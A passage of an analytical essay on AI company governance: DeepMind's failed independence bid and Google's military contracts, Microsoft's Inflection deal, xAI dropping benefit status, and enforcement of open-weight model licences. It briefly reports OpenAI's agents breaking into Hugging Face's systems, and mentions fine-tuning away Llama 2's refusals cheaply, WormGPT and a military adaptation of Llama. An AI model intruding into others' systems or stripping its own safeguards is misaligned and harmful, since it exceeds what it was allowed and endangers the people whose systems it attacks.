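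DeepMind replied publicly that its partnership with Google had been extraordinarily successful and had made its research breakthroughs possible. Neither company gave a detailed reason for ending the talks.

Google most likely refused to let DeepMind become independent because it had little to gain from agreeing. It already owned DeepMind and was covering its losses, and *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes Google as eager to make money from the research. Under the guarantee structure, Google would have kept paying for the research but given up the right to decide how to use the results. Mallaby reports that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to persuade Google to let DeepMind go, but no known term of the 2014 sale obliged Google to agree.

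The founders' main weakness was their dependence on Google's money. In its 2017 accounts, DeepMind relied on a written assurance that Google would support it for at least another twelve months. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million that year and spent £200 million on staff alone. According to Mondadori Store's summary, Olson's book argues more broadly that DeepMind and OpenAI needed huge sums, which Google and Microsoft supplied in return for power.

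The founders' one strong threat was to leave and take researchers with them. Many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson thought this gave him considerable power. But leaving early would have been expensive. Hassabis's stock from the sale was probably worth around £100 million, and a source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' final payouts by two years. Hassabis would also have lost the computing power he needed to build AGI. Mallaby describes a common criticism that Hassabis is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. If that is fair, he was unlikely to leave over legal structure.

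### From merger to military contracts

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google wanted to combine its AI researchers, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, reports that he told Mallaby at about this time, "This is wartime." He had gained a larger laboratory and more computers, but DeepMind was now part of Google's main AI effort and would be much harder to separate.

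The remaining limit on military work was a Google-wide policy. In 2018 thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles. These listed, under "Applications we will not pursue", weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The policy also meant giving up potential revenue, because Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion government contract that year.

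On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later argued that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. He also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles," because Google still required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

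Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over Google's military work, replies that the new test, which weighs benefits against harms, is not a principle, because a real principle binds people beforehand and still holds when breaking it looks worthwhile. He is right that the test is a different kind of rule. Employees can point to a definite ban on weapons, but a weighing of benefits and harms can come out either way, which leaves the decision with management. Google was nevertheless free to replace the ban with the test, because it had written the principles itself and had no obligation to anyone to keep them.

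The new rule still has some effect. According to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, though the official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

Two months later Google let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the terms to one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request and accepted that it could not veto lawful operations. More than 600 employees had just asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, to refuse classified work. In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own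 AI researchers*, a DeepMind researcher said that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. Google replied that it remained opposed to domestic mass surveillance and to autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

If the founders had won the licence they sought, which banned use in weapons, Google would have needed DeepMind's agreement to any contract that allowed such use. They did not get it. Turner later sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, and Turner says they never evaluated it. Turner concedes that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

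### Who decides on a release

DeepMind is legally an ordinary subsidiary. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that DeepMind Holdings Limited controls at least 75% of the votes and can appoint or remove directors. DeepMind's directors have the usual duty to promote the company's success, and the company does research for the rest of the group.

Google DeepMind has an internal AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its members work for the company whose models they assess, and the council is not known to have a veto.

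In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the unit and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took charge and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a memo to staff about the change, Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work".

If Kavukcuoglu wanted to delay the model that could help amateurs break into hospital networks, Pichai could overrule him, and Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, so other shareholders could not elect a board to reverse the delay if both founders supported it. If the founders opposed the delay, nobody at DeepMind would have a legal means of holding the model back.

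### AlphaFold and the advantages of a rich parent

DeepMind's best argument for staying with Google is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Biologists need these structures to understand diseases and design drugs, but working out a single one in a laboratory can take months or years. In July 2021, three months after the independence talks ended, DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and a free database of predictions. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2024.

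A company that had to live on its own income might well have charged drug makers for this. DeepMind could give it away because Google paid its costs, and Google's money is still an advantage. In March 2026, by contrast, OpenAI was projecting a $14 billion loss for the year and testing advertisements.

AlphaFold shows that a public purpose can survive without legal protection, at least while it does not hurt the owner's business. The release brought Google scientific prestige and did not threaten its search or advertising business. DeepMind shared less as the technology's commercial value grew. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop drugs with AI, and Hassabis runs it. When the two companies introduced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code and offered outsiders a web service for non-commercial use only. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November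 and made the weights available to academics, still without commercial rights.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that outside a listed company, "We might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests." Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing.

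## Inflection AI and xAI: two public benefit corporations that changed course

Like Dean's Discovery Loop, Inflection AI and xAI began as public benefit corporations. Inflection kept the status, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and almost all its staff, and took a licence to its models. Elon Musk's xAI dropped the status about a year after its launch and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Nobody is known to have tried to stop either change on the public's behalf.

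### What Microsoft bought from Inflection

The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started Inflection in March 2022 with Reid Hoffman and the AI researcher Karén Simonyan. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot designed as a supportive companion. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) gives the company's legal purpose as using AI to "improve human well-being and productivity" while working for the common good. It describes public benefit status as "a modest step in the right direction".

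By June 2023 Inflection had raised $1.3 billion, partly in cloud credit, from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. But Pi struggled to keep its users. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes what followed in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The deal had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and the vast majority accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
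- Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for recruiting the staff.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft lent some of its new employees back to Inflection for a time, to give engineering support to their replacements.

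The CMA blacked out the prices. A person familiar with the deal told Hu and Varghese that Microsoft was paying about $650 million in cash (*Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*). Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reports that $620 million of this was for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Another unnamed source told Fast Company Middle East that the total was probably more than $1 billion, including the staff's pay.

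Inflection used the licence fee to repay some investors 1.5 times what they had put in. VentureBeat's *Inflection AI reveals new team and plan to embed emotional AI* reports that the company had raised $1.525 billion. The $650 million was less than half of that, so Inflection could not have repaid everyone on those terms.

Inflection kept its name, its models and Pi. In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company described the change as a "renewed emphasis" on building custom models for businesses and promised Pi's users continued access. Two months later, in *Redefining the Future of AI* (2024), the new chief executive, Sean White, still called the company a "Public Benefit Company". In August 2024 it capped how many messages free users could send. White told Tech Brew (2025) that by March 2025 the company had bought two small software companies and was supplying a wealth-management firm with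 a system that ran inside the firm's own network.

### Why the regulator treated the hiring as a merger

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise is a set of business activities, not a legal entity, so a company can acquire one without buying shares. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had taken over some of Inflection's activities or had merely hired people and licensed software.

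Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Each employee had decided individually to resign and accept its offer, and the offers did not depend on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. Microsoft had wanted its own licence only so that the new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

The CMA was not persuaded. It reasoned that AI models quickly become obsolete unless people who understand them keep improving them, so the team was the core of the business and its know-how alone could amount to an enterprise. At Microsoft, the former Inflection staff had also continued with at least the consumer side of their old plans. Hiring them together gave Microsoft a group with shared projects and ways of working, which it could not have got by recruiting the same number of people who had never worked together. The fact that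 the staff had resigned individually did not change this, particularly as Microsoft had made its offers conditional on the agreement not to sue.

The CMA's reasoning is convincing because Microsoft's own explanation of the licence supports it. If the staff needed Inflection's intellectual property to do their new jobs safely, those jobs were probably similar to their old ones.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. For this case it counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, which gave Microsoft 60–70% of UK web visits to the chatbots in its sample. Pi added no more than five percentage points, and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. The CMA had to decide whether customers would lose a significant competitor, and it had no power to ask whether Inflection was abandoning its public purpose.

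Other companies have since made similar deals. Amazon hired the founders of the AI developer Adept and licensed its technology in June 2024, and Google did the same with Character.AI that August.

### Why the purpose stayed behind

The Delaware Code requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its purpose against profit, and Inflection followed the code's wording closely when it described its own duties. An engineer who has resigned has no such duty, and neither does a customer or licensee. Within a day, Suleyman went from having this duty at Inflection to answering to Microsoft's shareholders.

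Inflection could not have kept its staff by contract either. California, where it was based, has refused since 1872 to enforce most agreements that stop people from practising their trade, and in 2024 it extended the ban to agreements signed in other states. An exception for people who sell a business and promise not to compete with the buyer would not have helped Inflection keep its employees.

Microsoft's licence protected it from a trade secret suit. Inflection might also have had a claim over an executive who recruited colleagues for a new employer before resigning, and the agreement not to sue removed that risk. The deal needed Inflection's consent only for these two agreements, so its board had some power to set conditions only there.

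The directors could defend their decision. The company was struggling to compete, Microsoft could pay for the team to continue its work, investors got money back, and Pi stayed online. A court applying the lenient standard for public benefit corporations would probably have accepted that defence. But the same deal could have ended a delay imposed for safety. If Inflection's board had been holding back a finished model because it could help amateurs break into hospital networks, Microsoft would have hired the people who knew how to run the model and, unless the licence excluded it, gained the right to use it.

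### How xAI gained and lost its status

Musk's xAI launched in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. The public learned of this from Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, which The Information published after xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023.

xAI's stated purpose is to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. This is the standard definition of public benefit in Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, and it applies to every Nevada benefit corporation. Nevada also lets a company add a specific aim, such as developing AI safely, but the passage quoted from xAI's filing doesn't mention AI.

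Nevada's records show that xAI had removed the public benefit language by 9 May 2024, Sacra reports. The company did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025, when the broadcaster CNBC reported it from the state's records. Musk was by then a year into a federal lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, which he had filed three months after xAI dropped the public benefit language.

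xAI is not known to have explained its decision. It announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, so investors may have preferred an ordinary company, though there is no direct evidence of this. Sacra calls the status "one of the few formal legal checks" on a company that put speed first. It was a weak check, since a Nevada director who fails to pursue the public benefit does not have to pay damages for it. What xAI escaped was mainly the duty to report in public every year, along with a demanding vote on any merger that would end the status.

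### A harder vote in Nevada than in Delaware

Nevada makes the status much harder to drop than Delaware does.

| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to drop the status | Two-thirds of every class and series of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote | A majority of the outstanding voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher threshold |
| Merger that ends the status | The same two-thirds vote | The ordinary rules for mergers |
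| Report on public benefit | Every year, on the company's website, using an outside standard | Every two years, to stockholders |
| Who can sue over the purpose | The company, any director, a holder of 2% of any class or series, and anyone the charter or bylaws name | Stockholders with 2% of all shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company |

If a company had 900 million founders' shares and a separate class of 100 million investors' shares, with one vote per share, the founders could drop its public benefit status in Delaware without any investor's support, as long as the board agreed. In Nevada, holders of 34 million investors' shares could block the change.

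Delaware's legislature dropped the two-thirds rule in 2020. The rule had applied to companies becoming public benefit corporations as well as those giving up the status, as Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* explains. The reform probably attracted companies that would have hesitated to make a commitment they could not easily reverse, but it also weakened that commitment.

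If xAI followed Nevada law, at least two-thirds of every class of shares approved the change, so any outside investors with their own class or series must have agreed to it. Nevada's rule protects a public purpose when shareholders disagree about it, but not when nearly all of them are willing to drop it.

The annual report is also a limited safeguard, because the board assesses the company's compliance itself. It must use a standard developed by an independent organisation, but nobody has to audit or certify the result. The Decoder reported that Nevada requires an outsider to make the assessment each year, but the statute does not. If xAI's financial year ended in December, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, around the time it gave up the status.

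### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI acquired X (formerly Twitter) on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation, so neither deal required a vote on that status.

xAI needed a wealthy owner. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described it as burdened with billions of dollars of debt and earning very little compared with SpaceX. It was also under regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot had spread sexualised images. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

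SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation, published its prospectus in May 2026 and listed its shares some months before Anthropic did. Musk held 85.1% of the votes when it filed, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Most of his votes came from a class of shares that carry ten votes each, and he owned 93.6% of that class, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Shareholders must take complaints to arbitration rather than a jury, and need $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares to put a proposal to a vote, according to New Space Economy's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026).

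Musk could therefore delay a dangerous Grok model for as long as he liked, or release it, and investors could not vote him out for either choice. At SpaceX, he alone has this freedom from investors, whereas seven founders and a trust share it at Anthropic. SpaceX also has no legal duty to balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose.

### Who could have objected

Inflection's investors could have refused to give up their claims against Microsoft, which might have held up the job offers. Assuming Inflection is a Delaware company, holders of 2% of its shares could also have sued the directors for neglecting the public purpose. They would have had an unusually good argument that there was a possible conflict of interest, because Hoffman sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft. If he took part in Inflection's decision, a court might have examined it more closely. But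 investors who were getting their money back had little reason to sue, and none is known to have done so.

At xAI, holders of just over a third of any class of shares could have blocked the change in 2024, but no attempt to do so is publicly known. Nevada law does not list the state attorney general or any other official among those who may sue over the company's public benefit purpose. Directors also owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so an xAI user who learned of the change from the press in 2025 had no claim.

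### Making the status last

An independent holder of votes would have made the biggest difference at xAI. Nevada requires every class of shares to approve the loss of benefit status, so Musk could have protected the company's public benefit purpose by creating a class with a single share and giving it to an independent trust. The trust could have vetoed the change even if its share carried no other votes. A Delaware company has to write such a veto into its charter, much as OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the Foundation's approval before the company changes its mission.

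A trust that could only veto charter changes would not have helped Inflection, which never changed its charter. The trust would also have needed the power to stop the company from licensing its main models or releasing its legal claims. The staff could still have left, but Microsoft would have faced the lawsuits it paid to avoid, and that might have given the trust enough bargaining power to obtain safety conditions.

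The licence could have included those conditions. For example, Inflection could have required Microsoft to test Inflection's models before releasing them, and to impose the same duty on anyone it passed them to. Microsoft would presumably have paid less. Inflection would also have been reluctant to enforce the terms, since it relied on Microsoft for credit and had just put its latest model, Inflection-2.5, on Microsoft's cloud. The contract would therefore have had to give an independent body the right to enforce them. Even then, the terms would have applied only to Inflection's existing models and whatever Microsoft built from them, not to a new model that Suleyman's team designed from scratch.

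## Open-weight licences from Llama to DeepSeek

Inflection licensed its models to one company and could have bargained over the terms. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has to set the licence terms in advance, without knowing who will use them. Some of these licences allow almost anything, while others ban long lists of uses or require cloud companies to negotiate before selling access. The developer cannot reliably take back a downloaded copy under any of them.

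### What a developer gives up and keeps

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses trade secret protection for them and can no longer see what people do with the model, correct faults in their copies or switch those copies off. But its training data and methods stay private unless it publishes those too, and it alone decides whether to publish its next model.

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Anyone can now modify and run the model, but according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Moonshot withheld some of the training data and parts of the training process, so outsiders could not rebuild it from scratch.

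Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and few people own a server that can hold them. That limit is loosening, though. Meta's largest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, ran on two linked Mac desktops in the company's own tests, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026).

Developers publish weights partly because other companies then help distribute the model by running it on their own computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that this is especially attractive to Chinese developers, since US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Openness also attracts attention. According to Graham and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope*, Moonshot began publishing weights after its first model, which was closed, found few users.

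### The terms compared

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence that universities and companies have long used for software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of its V3 model under its own licence, which banned military use among other things, but it later moved newer versions of V3 to the MIT licence. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive but grants users the patent rights they need and withdraws those rights from anyone who files a patent suit over the model.

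Meta introduced its commercial Llama licence with Llama 2 in July 2023. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. The licence counted users in the month before the model's release, so a company that passed the threshold later did not need permission. In practice the clause shut out a handful of Meta's largest competitors. A separate use policy banned weapons, military work and crime, among other uses. If Meta ended the licence because a user had broken its terms, the user had to delete the model.

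Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, has a new licence with a much lower threshold. Any company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue over 12 months passes $20 million. The licence also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses, and requires products built on the model to carry a label naming it.

Moonshot had adopted a similar revenue rule for K3 in July. The clause, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), counts the total revenue of the licensee and its affiliates. A cloud company with sales of $25 million would therefore need an agreement with Moonshot even if only $100,000 of that came from K3. The rule applies only to companies that sell others access to models, so a hospital group with sales of $5 billion can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement. The definition quoted in The Indian Express'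 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* also exempts products in which the model merely powers particular features.

The international research project BigScience released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). Businesses of any size may sell the model, but nobody may use it for purposes such as exploiting children, interpreting medical results or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model made from it, must impose the same bans on the recipient. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, though it has no means of doing that to a copy someone has downloaded.

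A copyleft licence lets people change and share a work if they share the result on the same terms. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) distinguishes weak copyleft, which covers only the modified parts, from strong copyleft, which typically covers the whole derivative work. If strong copyleft applied to training, a developer that trained a model on code under such a licence might have to publish the model.

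*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that popular code models had been trained on a dataset containing copyleft code. Existing licences do not clearly require such models to be open. In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (2025), Shanklin and colleagues proposed the Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would require anyone who trains a generative model on code published under it to make the model open too.

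Fair use could undermine this condition, because a developer needs a licence only for acts that copyright would otherwise forbid. If training on lawfully acquired code is fair use, as the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held for books, a developer could train on the code and ignore the condition, unless it had separately agreed to it as a contract.

| Licence | Limits on business | Forbidden uses | What modified versions must carry |
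|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek R1) | None | None | The copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | None | None | The licence text, notices and a record of changes |
| Llama licence | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | A long list, including military use | Meta's licence |
| Muse licence | Agreement needed to sell hosted access above $20 million in revenue | Include military and critical infrastructure use | A "Built with Muse Spark Open" label on products |
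| BLOOM's RAIL | None | A long list | The same forbidden uses |
| Contextual copyleft (proposed) | Models trained on the code must be open | Not its main purpose | The duty to stay open |

### Which models are open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights and the complete training code, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

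DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss have suitable licences but fail this test because their developers published neither the full training code nor enough information about the data. Llama fails on both disclosure and its licence. BLOOM's developers disclosed far more, but it still fails because its licence forbids some uses, and the OSI requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. A developer that bans the use of its model in weapons therefore cannot call the model open source under this definition.

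Some critics find the definition too weak because it does not require developers to release their training data. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, calls a model open source only if its architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public under unrestricted licences. He names OLMo from the Allen Institute, GPT-NeoX from EleutherAI and K2 from LLM360 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) among the few that qualify. The OSI's reason for not requiring the data is that developers often cannot lawfully republish material such as medical records, so a stricter rule would exclude models trained on it.

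Meta rejected the definition for a different reason, saying that no single definition of open-source AI existed, and Zuckerberg still calls Meta's models open source. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight".

The open-source label has some legal value in Europe because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains. In 2025 the European Commission advised that a licence with a user threshold does not qualify. For most users, though, the licence matters more than the label. A business that only wants to run a model does not need the training data, but a researcher checking what the model learned, and from what, does.

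### Selling a model without its safeguards

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and sells the result to people who want to break into hospital networks. Removing the refusals is cheap; Gade and colleagues did it to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

Under the MIT or Apache licence, the developer has no claim as long as the seller keeps the required notices, though the police may have a case. Something similar happened in 2023, when a seller offered criminals WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. The seller said it ran on GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI had published under Apache 2.0.

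If the licence forbids the use, the developer could first sue for copyright infringement. It would have to show that copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful, and that the seller did more than break a promise. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over a program that played an online game automatically, a US federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is a condition of the permission and the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distributing the work. Selling modified copies probably meets the second requirement, but a buyer who only puts questions to a hosted copy may not be infringing.

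If the claim succeeded, the developer could get a court order against the seller. It could also send takedown notices to websites that host the modified weights. This would be the quickest remedy, because hosts tend to comply rather than risk liability.

A contract claim avoids the doubt about copyright, but it works only against someone who accepted the terms. Meta made people agree to the Llama licence before downloading from its website, so it would have a fairly good claim against a seller who got the model there. It would have a weak claim against a seller who found a copy on a file-sharing network, and probably none against buyers who never saw the licence. Meta would struggle to recover money even from a seller who had agreed to the licence, because it gives the model away and so has little lost income to claim. It would mainly want a court order to stop the sales.

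Neither claim would recover the copies already sold. A court can order a known seller to delete its files, but it cannot find every buyer, and a judgment from California has little force in a country that will not recognise it.

The best-known breach led to no reported legal action. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, two of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built by training a Llama model on 100,000 military conversation records. When Reuters reported on the work that November, Meta told the agency that it violated Meta's terms. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* cited the episode as evidence of how little control Meta has over models running on servers abroad. Days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its own policy's ban on military use by opening Llama to US defence agencies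 and their contractors.

No court is publicly known to have enforced a forbidden-use clause in an open-weight licence. The nearest precedents concern copying. When the weights of the first Llama leaked in March 2023, Meta got GitHub to remove a tool for downloading them with a takedown notice, but copies were already circulating on file-sharing networks. For ordinary software, a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that the terms of an open-source licence can be conditions enforceable through copyright. But that case involved human-written code, which copyright clearly protected.

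Commercial terms are easier to enforce than safety terms because they target cloud companies with known addresses and reputations to protect. Willison found seven providers offering K3 when its weights came out, most at the same price as Moonshot. Graham and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" and expect almost every host to have to negotiate. They also point out that requiring agreements makes the model easier to regulate, while the US government is considering restrictions on Chinese models. A government can forbid American companies to sign agreements with Moonshot much more easily than it can stop people from downloading the weights.

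A developer could use the same leverage for safety by letting hosts sell access to the model only if they kept its safeguards on and cut off customers who attacked hospitals. That would not stop a criminal with a private server, but it would cover people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

### Monopoly or recall

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model's weights protects the public from its owner. Once many people hold a copy, the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw the model after a change of strategy, and neither can a later owner. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe.

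After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that summer, Hugging Face wanted AI tools to analyse the attack logs, but closed commercial tools treated the logs as potentially malicious. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, according to The Indian Express's *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. A defender who relies on another company's service also depends on that company's rules about what counts as an attack.

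The case against publishing weights is that the developer also gives up its power to protect the public. Suppose a developer learns six months after release that its model can help amateurs break into hospital networks. It can suspend the model that afternoon if the model runs only on its own servers. If the weights are public, it can publish a warning and a safer version, but people who want the dangerous version will keep it. The safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporate structures all depend on someone still being able to stop the model. OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release of open weights only before it happened.

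The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before the first large language models. He separated openness about code and scientific results from openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals. He expected most kinds of openness to do good in the short term, because more people could use the technology and build on it. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed to him good in the long term too.

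Bostrom's main worry was that open code and science would shrink the leader's advantage as advanced AI approached. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first, while one that is a month ahead would be overtaken. Openness might therefore leave many developers competing so closely that none could slow down for safety without losing. It would also make it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, which he counted in its favour. How to weigh these effects depended partly on whose welfare counts, since people alive today gain more from getting AI quickly than future generations do.

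His argument about the leader's advantage has held up fairly well. Under its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead, and a nearly equal model that anyone can download makes such a lead harder to keep. Jasser reports that K3 ranked among the top five on a leading index of model ability in July 2026. But Moonshot's openness may not be the main reason the lead narrowed, since US officials accuse the company of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's closed model. If they are right, keeping weights secret did not preserve the lead either.

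In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had served software well but argued that for some highly capable models the risks might outweigh the benefits. They suggested getting many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers access to a closed model. Such access would help researchers check a model for flaws, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, and the owner could still withdraw it.

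Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. They reviewed studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most had not made this comparison. But they agreed that a developer cannot withdraw access to weights it has published.

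Marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, is the right measure, but it changes with each release. Publishing a model that can break into hospital computer systems adds little danger if an equally capable one is already widely available to download. It adds a great deal if the only other such models are closed and their developers restrict the dangerous features, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first developer to publish a model with a particular dangerous ability therefore decides for everyone that the ability will be public, and later developers can truthfully say that their own releases add little risk.

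Each side in the 2026 debate had commercial reasons for its view. In July, 25 companies signed a letter urging the US government not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, and the number of signatories reportedly doubled within a day. Nvidia, whose chips run these models, backed the campaign. OpenAI and Google signed, but Anthropic and Amazon did not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, called that month for safety tests on "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Such tests are more important for open models, because they are the last chance to stop a release.

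### How Meta closed its models and partly reopened them

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing Llama openly did not hurt Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike its rivals, did not depend on selling access to AI models (Fortune, 2025). He was less committed by July 2025, when he cited safety concerns in a memo about superintelligence and wrote that Meta would have to be "rigorous" about what it open-sourced, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*.

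In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, without publishing the weights. It offered selected partners a private preview, which Fortune (2026) considered even more restrictive than competitors' paid services. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, under Apache 2.0. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) called this a partial return to openness. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, based on a version Meta had released as a closed model in August. Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who runs its AI division, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. In November Meta launched the small Muse Ember as a paid service, according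 to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

Safety may explain part of this. Keeping a model closed at first lets a developer see how people misuse it before releasing the weights, which cannot be undone. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to keep it safe without the protections built into Meta's own services. But Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders could not check its safety claims while the release could still be stopped.

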